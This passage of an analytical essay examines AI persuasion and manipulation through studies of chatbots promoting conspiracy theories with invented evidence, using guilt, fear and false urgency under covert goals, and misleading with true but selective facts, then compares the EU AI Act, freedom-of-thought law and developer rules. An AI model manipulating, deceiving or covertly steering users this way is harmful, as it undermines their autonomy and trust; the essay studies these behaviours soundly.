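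The first and last messages contain the same argument, so readers can't tell them apart by reading it. To judge the messages, readers need to know who sent each one. The entries in the indifference column depend even more on facts about the persuader, such as what the prompt asked for and which drafts the system rejected.

Whether the flood of claims is manipulative depends mainly on the audience. A transport economist might recognise most of the 37 claims and spot the weak ones, while the driver can only be impressed or give up.

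Whether one-sided evidence and tailored claims are manipulative depends largely on the setting. People expect a campaign leaflet to leave things out, but not a chatbot they consult as a neutral adviser. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, even the comparison group read cards that favoured one option, so one-sidedness alone was not what the researchers were testing for. Tailoring is welcome when the driver asks what the charge would mean for someone like her, and less so when a campaign has studied her without her knowledge. It is also hard to detect from a single message, because detecting it requires comparing what the campaign told her with what it told the shopkeeper next door.

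El-Sayed and colleagues suggest using language models to classify text as manipulative. Such a classifier could probably detect a message that shames the driver, and could detect the invented bus times if it had access to reliable figures. It could not detect the missing traffic data or the fictional neighbour without information about what the campaign left out and who was really writing.

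## Experiments that test how minds are changed

Suppose the campaign sends its sound argument to one group of drivers and its invented bus times to another, and support for the charge rises by 8 points in both. Only the second group has reason to complain, even though the effects are the same size. A large effect isn't suspicious in itself. If the charge would halve bus journey times, people who learn this probably should change their minds a good deal. An experiment can help us judge whether persuasion is legitimate only if it compares the effect with something else, such as how far the same AI can move people towards a falsehood.

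### Comparison with deliberative polls

A deliberative poll is designed to show what the public would think about a question if people had time to study it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefings, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree. The organisers then repeat the survey. Few people would describe the resulting changes of opinion as manipulation.

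*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four American polls of this kind as a standard for AI influence. It took 65 proposals from the polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and the design of chatbots. 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one subject before and after a chat with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The models had no instruction to persuade, only to keep their name and developer secret. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead of the proposals.

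About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said that the chat had changed their views. People who discussed the proposals with an AI tended to move towards the same ones that poll participants had moved towards. This association was statistically significant both for the proposals about chatbots and for the others. The travel group showed no sign of it, but that group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and could more easily have hidden a weak association. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities, such as how accurate and enjoyable it was.

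The polls also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, while the AI conversations produced no detectable change. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that sycophancy explains the difference, though they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that people meet their opponents in a deliberative poll but don't meet anyone when they chat with an AI.

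Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural, because people who disagree about taxes can still agree that deliberation is a fair way to form a view about them. But the benchmark compares only people's final views, not how they reached them. If a deliberative poll had moved people towards the congestion charge, a chatbot that moved them equally far by inventing bus times would match the poll as well as one that gave accurate times. A chatbot with a political leaning would also match if the poll's participants happened to move the same way. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the AI did anything wrong, since it may have mentioned something important that the briefings left out.

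The researchers accept much of this. They write that similar shifts don't imply similar mechanisms, and they advise against training models to match the polls. The benchmark seems more useful for flagging models that need a closer look. For example, one of the proposals would let chatbots draw on users' past conversations without informing them. If a developer's model moved people towards that proposal when deliberation had moved them away, someone should read the transcripts. But the benchmark would miss trickery, pressure or hidden influence that led people to the same result as the poll.

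### Persuasion towards truth and falsehood

Researchers can also check whether an AI persuades better when it is right. One measure of this is truth sensitivity:

$$\text{truth sensitivity} = E_{\text{true}} - E_{\text{false}}$$

Here $E_{\text{true}}$ is how far the AI moves people towards true claims when it argues for them, and $E_{\text{false}}$ is how far it moves them towards false ones. For example, a hypothetical AI that moves people 12 points towards true claims and 11 points towards false ones scores 1. It is very persuasive, but only slightly more so when its claims are true. An AI that moves people 2 points towards true claims and 1 point towards false ones would also score 1, so the score should be reported with both effects.

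In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured both effects. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with an AI that argued either for or against it. In all but the third experiment, the prompt allowed the AI to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth. The table shows the average change in belief toward the AI's position, on a 100-point scale, and the resulting truth sensitivity.

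| AI | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for it | Truth sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 11.0 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 |

Chance could explain the first two scores, and the last three have margins of error of roughly 5 to 8 points. There was also no control group that talked about something else. If belief would have fallen by 1 point anyway, the measured effect towards the truth is 1 point too high, the measured effect towards the theory is 1 point too low, and the score is 2 points too high. Small scores are therefore best treated as zero.

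A high score can reflect the model's behaviour rather than the audience's judgement. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it tried to do so in only about a fifth of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14.0 points. Its users had few falsehoods to recognise. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate worked partly in the same way, because the model then failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. When Costello and colleagues excluded such conversations, the advantage for truth shrank from about 6 points to about 3.

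When GPT-4o did promote a theory under that instruction, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It seems to have done this by paltering, or misleading people with true statements, as the campaign does with its asthma figure. Even without the instruction, falsehoods weren't essential. In the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations promoting a theory, belief rose by 11.5 points. Fact-checkers who check each claim in such a conversation may find little to correct.

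People's impressions of the AI did little to protect them. In the first experiment, they thought it gave them more new information and rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. They thought it equally unbiased in both cases.

Truth did have an advantage on some other measures. In the first experiment, the AI moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, but only 7% when it argued for it. In the fourth, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The proportion who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it. No model that argued for a theory raised that proportion by more than 9 points, and even the largest increases fell just short of statistical significance. People may be more careful about what they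 say in public than about what they believe, so an AI's truth sensitivity depends on whether researchers measure beliefs or public statements.

Truth sensitivity most closely matches the version of the trickery account that requires a belief to be actually faulty. It doesn't detect pressure, because an AI that shamed people into true beliefs but failed to shame them into false ones would score very well.

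### Warning people beforehand

If people resist an AI more once they know what it may be doing, part of its influence depended on their not knowing. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested whether such knowledge increases resistance in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Their September 2026 paper had not yet been peer-reviewed. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, and in the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political issues, such as the minimum wage. The AI argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant started near the middle.

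Before the conversation, some participants read a short general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may select information to favour one side. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning and also learned which answer their AI had been instructed to persuade them of.

The general warning reduced the change of opinion by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. The version that revealed the AI's goal reduced it by 3.5 points, which was not detectably different from the general warning's effect. Combining all the results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the change by 48%. The warnings did not detectably reduce trust in AI in general.

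The 48% reduction depends on how the results are pooled. When the researchers pooled them in points instead of percentages, a warning reduced the average change by 2.1 points, a quarter of the 8.4-point change without one. Neither calculation is a mistake; they weight the experiments differently. The 48% figure may also understate how much persuasion a warning prevents, because of regression to the mean. The AI mostly argued against people's starting views, so some people would have drifted toward its position anyway, and no warning could prevent that. If 2 points of an 8-point change were drift and a warning removed 4 points, it would have removed half of the total change but two-thirds of the 6 points due to persuasion.

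In the ablation experiments by Costello and colleagues, by contrast, telling conspiracy believers that the AI aimed to change their minds made no detectable difference. The two findings may not conflict, since that study could not rule out a 48% cut, or about 5 points.

If the difference is real, the wording may explain it. The believers learned only that the AI had an aim, whereas the warning also gave people reasons to doubt its accuracy and balance. Everyone knows that a barrister has an aim, and juries still believe a barrister's evidence when it is good. This would also explain why revealing the AI's goal added so little to a warning that had already questioned its reliability. (Who is speaking may matter even less, since *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that such conversations worked even when people took the AI for a human.)

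The subject probably matters too. Orchinik and Rand point out that the political issues they studied have reasonable arguments on both sides, and that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. Someone who suspects that an argument about the minimum wage is one-sided can recall the other side's case, but someone who has just read a specific rebuttal of the main evidence for a factual belief may have nothing to replace it with. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing each message before each kind of conversation.

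The warning study only partly tests the account of manipulation as hidden influence, because the omitted facts stay hidden even after the warning. A warning that makes the AI less persuasive also may not make its influence fairer. In the invented example, the AI moves people 12 points towards the truth and 11 towards falsehood. If a warning halved both effects, to 6 and 5.5, people would be misled less but would also learn less, and truth sensitivity would fall from 1 to 0.5. A better warning would reduce only the movement towards falsehood. The experiments can't show whether this warning did that, because they didn't compare true claims with false ones.

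### How often an AI manipulates, and whether it works

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had some participants in Britain, the United States and India discuss public policy, fictional investment funds or fictional food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, while others read one-sided cards. A second language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception.

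The model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal. The second figure is more worrying for ordinary use because nobody had asked for manipulation. Although the model used the tactics more than three times as often when instructed to, it was barely more successful on policy. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many people who started neutral or on the AI's side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the AI's end of the scale.

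| Subject | Told to use manipulative tactics | Given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Investments | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Supplements | 59% | 50% | 58% |

The instruction to manipulate did seem to help with investments and supplements, although on supplements the manipulative AI did about as well as a set of cards. The tactics may therefore be of some use, but the researchers counted them only in the policy conversations and can't say how often the model used them elsewhere.

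People were less likely to shift toward the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged a group of outsiders. But the individual tactics were not randomly assigned. The model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

The counts also depend on the model that classified the replies. It was 95% accurate on clear examples, but on a harder set it matched human raters only 57% of the time. Experts agreed with the model slightly more often than chance, but agreed with the lay raters no more often than chance. If people can't agree on whether a sentence is a guilt trip, the 30.3% figure is rough, although the gap between the two prompts is probably too large for misclassification to explain.

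These tactics mostly match the accounts of manipulation based on pressure or on exploiting biases. None of the eight covers the selection of facts, so a chatbot that calmly reported the misleading asthma figure would count as using none of them. In DeepMind's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes manipulation more narrowly than the study does, as tricking people into harmful choices. That description would exclude manipulation that causes only process harm.

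### Whether people would stand by the change

None of these experiments settles whether an AI is indifferent to reasons, in Klenk's sense, or whether people would endorse their new opinion after learning how the AI had produced it. If the driver found out that the campaign had left out the other cities, she might drop her view, or she might say that the bus times had convinced her anyway, which would be some evidence that the opinion was her own.

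The conspiracy experiments come nearest to testing this. In some conversations, the AI encouraged people to believe a conspiracy theory. After these people rated their belief a second time, Costello and colleagues told them that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth, people whom the AI had argued out of a theory also had a corrective conversation, but their change of mind persisted. However, the second AI supplied new arguments about the theory, so people may have been responding to those rather than to learning that they had been misled.

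A cleaner experiment would show some participants, chosen at random, the AI's prompt and the kinds of tactics it had used, without further discussion of the issue. Everyone would then rate the issue again. The new ratings would still need interpreting, because someone who resents the campaign's methods may reject a well-founded belief, and someone else may defend a bad one to avoid admitting that a chatbot fooled him. Akbulut and colleagues already explain their deceptions to participants with a video and a quiz, but they take their last measurements beforehand. They could add one more rating after the quiz with little extra effort.

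## Limits set by law and by AI developers

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to decide which kinds of influence to forbid while philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is. To see how their rules differ, suppose the driver's city is in the European Union, and the campaign for the congestion charge offers residents a free chatbot that plans journeys. Whenever someone complains about traffic, the chatbot argues for the charge. Everything it writes is true, but it has been prompted never to mention the campaign or admit that it takes a side.

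### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. National authorities enforce it on their own initiative or after a complaint, and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, also from February 2025, set out four conditions, and a system breaks the ban only if it meets all of them:

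1. Someone markets the system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines don't bind the courts, which may come to read the article differently.

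The campaign meets the first condition by running the chatbot. The second is harder to judge because everything the chatbot writes is true. But the European Commission counts misdirection (drawing attention to some content so that people miss the rest) as a possible subliminal technique. It also looks to EU consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead if the way a trader presents it distorts the customer's decision. The asthma figure that left out other cities might therefore qualify. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, since a model may learn such techniques from its training data or from feedback that rewards them. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

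If the chatbot had invented its bus times by accident, the campaign might say that language models make mistakes. The guidelines allow for such mistakes when the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, but not when the system is meant for sensitive settings such as elections.

The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion mainly by openness. Lawful persuaders may appeal to emotion, but they make the system's objectives clear, give accurate and relevant information, and help people weigh it. The journey planner hides its objective, so it is manipulative by this standard. Consent can also matter. An app that teaches a language by subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if its users know about the techniques and freely agree to them. The Commission adds that manipulation often benefits the manipulator and leaves the other person worse off, whereas persuasion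 benefits both. This is a less reliable sign, because an honest campaign may persuade the driver to vote for a charge that leaves her worse off.

The third condition concerns her behaviour. If she comes to favour the charge but never votes or signs anything, the chatbot has changed her opinion but not yet her behaviour. The campaign's aim of winning her vote could still be enough. The guidelines define an informed decision as one made with knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on one's behaviour, and she doesn't know about those effects. But the impairment has to be substantial, and in Kalla's experiment eight weeks of covert argument had very little effect on people. A regulator could reasonably decide either way.

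The fourth condition, significant harm, is not met. The harms that count are mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic. A charge of €10 a day, paid on 200 days a year, would cost the driver €2,000. That is a lot of money, but she would owe it because the city had lawfully introduced the charge, even if she had voted against it. It would be odd for a regulator to treat a tax that voters approved as an injury to the people who pay it. One could argue that secret persuasion harms democracy, and the Commission accepts that wider social harms can add to individual ones. But it also requires significant effects on individuals in every case, and wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly observes that political profiling could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm. The question remains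 open, since Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, an article on the Act and disinformation, calls the term "significant harm" ambiguous.

In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the ban applies only when there is outcome harm as well as process harm. For example, the Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to make people quit smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and their health improves. Anyone who thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it helps them will find this too lenient.

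Consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, but it covers only commercial practices. The AI Act covers politics but has that threshold, so a covert political chatbot that makes only true claims can avoid both restrictions. Other European rules may still apply. Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. A separate regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires disclosure of political adverts. It allows online targeting only with personal data that people have provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used. If the journey planner's arguments count as advertising, the campaign's silence about its role is probably illegal.

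### An absolute right to freedom of thought

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights both protect freedom of thought, conscience and religion. They let states restrict how people *manifest* a religion or belief, for instance to protect public safety, but not what people think. Lawyers call this inner freedom the *forum internum*. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) explains that the Covenant protects it absolutely, so states may not interfere with it even in a public emergency. One reason for the difference is that restrictions on conduct protect other people, and a thought can endanger them only if someone acts on it.

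In his report as the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, Ahmed Shaheed found that courts had said very little about the right to freedom of thought. The UN's Human Rights Committee had, with one possible exception, decided such cases under other rights, and the European Court of Human Rights had also avoided the question. So he put together an account of the right from drafting records, judgments and scholarship. On this account, nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts, punish them for their thoughts, or alter their thoughts by impermissible means. Some people he consulted also wanted states to create conditions in which people can think freely. Others feared that governments would use such a duty as an excuse to control information. Proast had similarly defended penalties for religious dissenters as a way to make them think harder.

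Shaheed describes three impermissible ways to alter thoughts. *Coercion* uses force or threats, and the Covenant's drafters did not want it to cover "moral or intellectual persuasion". *Modification* changes the brain directly, as when doctors give someone psychoactive drugs without consent. *Manipulation* works through the person's own psychology, which makes it the hardest to tell apart from ordinary influence. He suggests asking four questions about it:

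- Did the person freely consent?
- Would a reasonable person notice the intended influence?
- Does the influencer use greater power to promote one story and shut out others?
- Does the influence do harm?

Some scholars think harm is necessary, while others think it only makes manipulation worse.

The journey planner does badly on the first three questions. The driver agreed to get help with her route, she has no way to notice the campaign, and the campaign decides what every user reads about the charge. If a violation doesn't require harm, the chatbot could violate her freedom of thought even though it probably doesn't break Article 5. She would have trouble enforcing that freedom, because the questions are suggestions for assessing cases, not settled law. The treaties also bind states, so she would have to complain that her government had failed to protect her from the campaign.

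There is also a strong objection to including manipulation in an absolute right, which is that the right would forbid ordinary advocacy unless it were defined narrowly. Parents coax children into eating vegetables, companies advertise, and governments run campaigns for organ donation. All of them change what people think, often without asking. If the right could be limited, a health ministry could defend its posters by pointing to the lives they save, but no benefit can justify violating an absolute right. An absolute right would also override the speaker's freedom of expression, which states may limit, whenever the two conflicted. Shaheed reports that scholars intensely dispute how narrow the definition should be, and one group he consulted said that the right doesn't "shield the individual from the thoughts of others".

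But if the definition covers only threats, drugs and brain stimulation, it gives the driver no protection from a chatbot. The four questions are an attempt at a definition in between, but weighing consent, power and harm case by case looks a lot like the balancing that an absolute right is supposed to rule out. It may be better to apply the absolute right only to coercion and modification, and to deal with manipulation through ordinary laws that allow exceptions.

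### What developers tell their models

A developer can forbid influence that the law permits, since it trains the model and decides how its customers may use it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January, is Anthropic's main text on this. It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its model to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Its list of honest qualities, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, includes being "Non-manipulative". Claude is supposed to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and to appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. This is close to El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion. The constitution also says it is a bad sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is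 influencing someone, which seems to count against the journey planner.

OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec*, whose October 2025 version commits the company not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". The February 2025 version was more specific, telling models not to facilitate "the targeted manipulation of political views", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The word "targeted" suggests that OpenAI was most worried about messages tailored to particular people or groups. In the British experiments, however, tailoring increased persuasion much less than a prompt that asked for facts did.

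OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update on conversations with teenagers and questions that rest on false premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an October update that covers memory and personalisation and removes most of the detailed guidance on style.

Anthropic's rule is mainly about how Claude itself may influence the person it is talking to, while OpenAI's commitment is about what others may do with its models. Both companies have to deal with customers whose interests conflict with their users'. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow a chain of command made up of OpenAI, developers and users, and justifies this by the value of "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". This justification makes sense when the person giving the instructions is also the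 person the model might influence. In the journey planner, however, the campaign gives the instructions and the driver's autonomy is at risk, so the model has to limit its obedience to protect her.

Anthropic's own interests could conflict with users' too. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticizes Claude's constitution for not addressing what happens when Claude's loyalty to Anthropic clashes with its commitment to an information environment people can trust. He also wants to know more about how Anthropic uses the document in training. Published rules describe what the developer wants, so someone still has to test whether the model follows them, which outsiders can partly do. Costello and colleagues, for instance, found that Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories very effectively when they told it to.

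### Persuasion in developers' risk frameworks

Developers also have risk frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards a model needs if it has them. OpenAI's framework used to track persuasion alongside abilities such as hacking, so the system card for o1 reported persuasion tests. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and left it to the Model Spec and its rules for customers. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse its manipulative abilities to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale.

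One argument for OpenAI's decision is that a model that explains things clearly will also persuade well, and whether this does damage depends largely on who uses it and how many people they reach. But a company can enforce rules for customers only if it finds out what they are doing, and thousands of conversations about bus routes won't look suspicious. Those rules also apply only after a model is released, whereas a threshold can delay the release.

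Nobody has a good way to tell when a model has crossed DeepMind's threshold. A survey can measure how much a chatbot persuades the people who talk to it, but not how many people would talk to it outside a survey. Counting guilt trips and false promises isn't a reliable test either, because in DeepMind's own studies more of these tactics didn't consistently come with more influence.

The table lists what each rule mainly depends on and how it would probably apply to the journey planner.

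| Rule | Depends mainly on | Journey planner |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Technique and harm | Allowed, for lack of significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure | Allowed if users know it is an AI |
| EU political advertising rules | Disclosure, and consent to targeting | Illegal if it counts as advertising |
| Freedom of thought, by Shaheed's questions | Technique, including concealment; harm disputed | Possibly a violation |
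| Claude's constitution | Technique | Against the rules |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Technique and purpose | Against the rules if it counts as manipulation |
| DeepMind's threshold | Ability to cause severe harm | Too small to matter |

Disclosure is the easiest of these to check, but it protects people only if it tells them something they can use. Under Article 50, the journey planner could announce that it is an AI and still hide the campaign. Labels of that kind made no detectable difference to persuasion in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning about inaccurate and one-sided AI reduced it. A label that named the campaign and disclosed that it had chosen the facts would give the driver a reason to look for the ones it left out.
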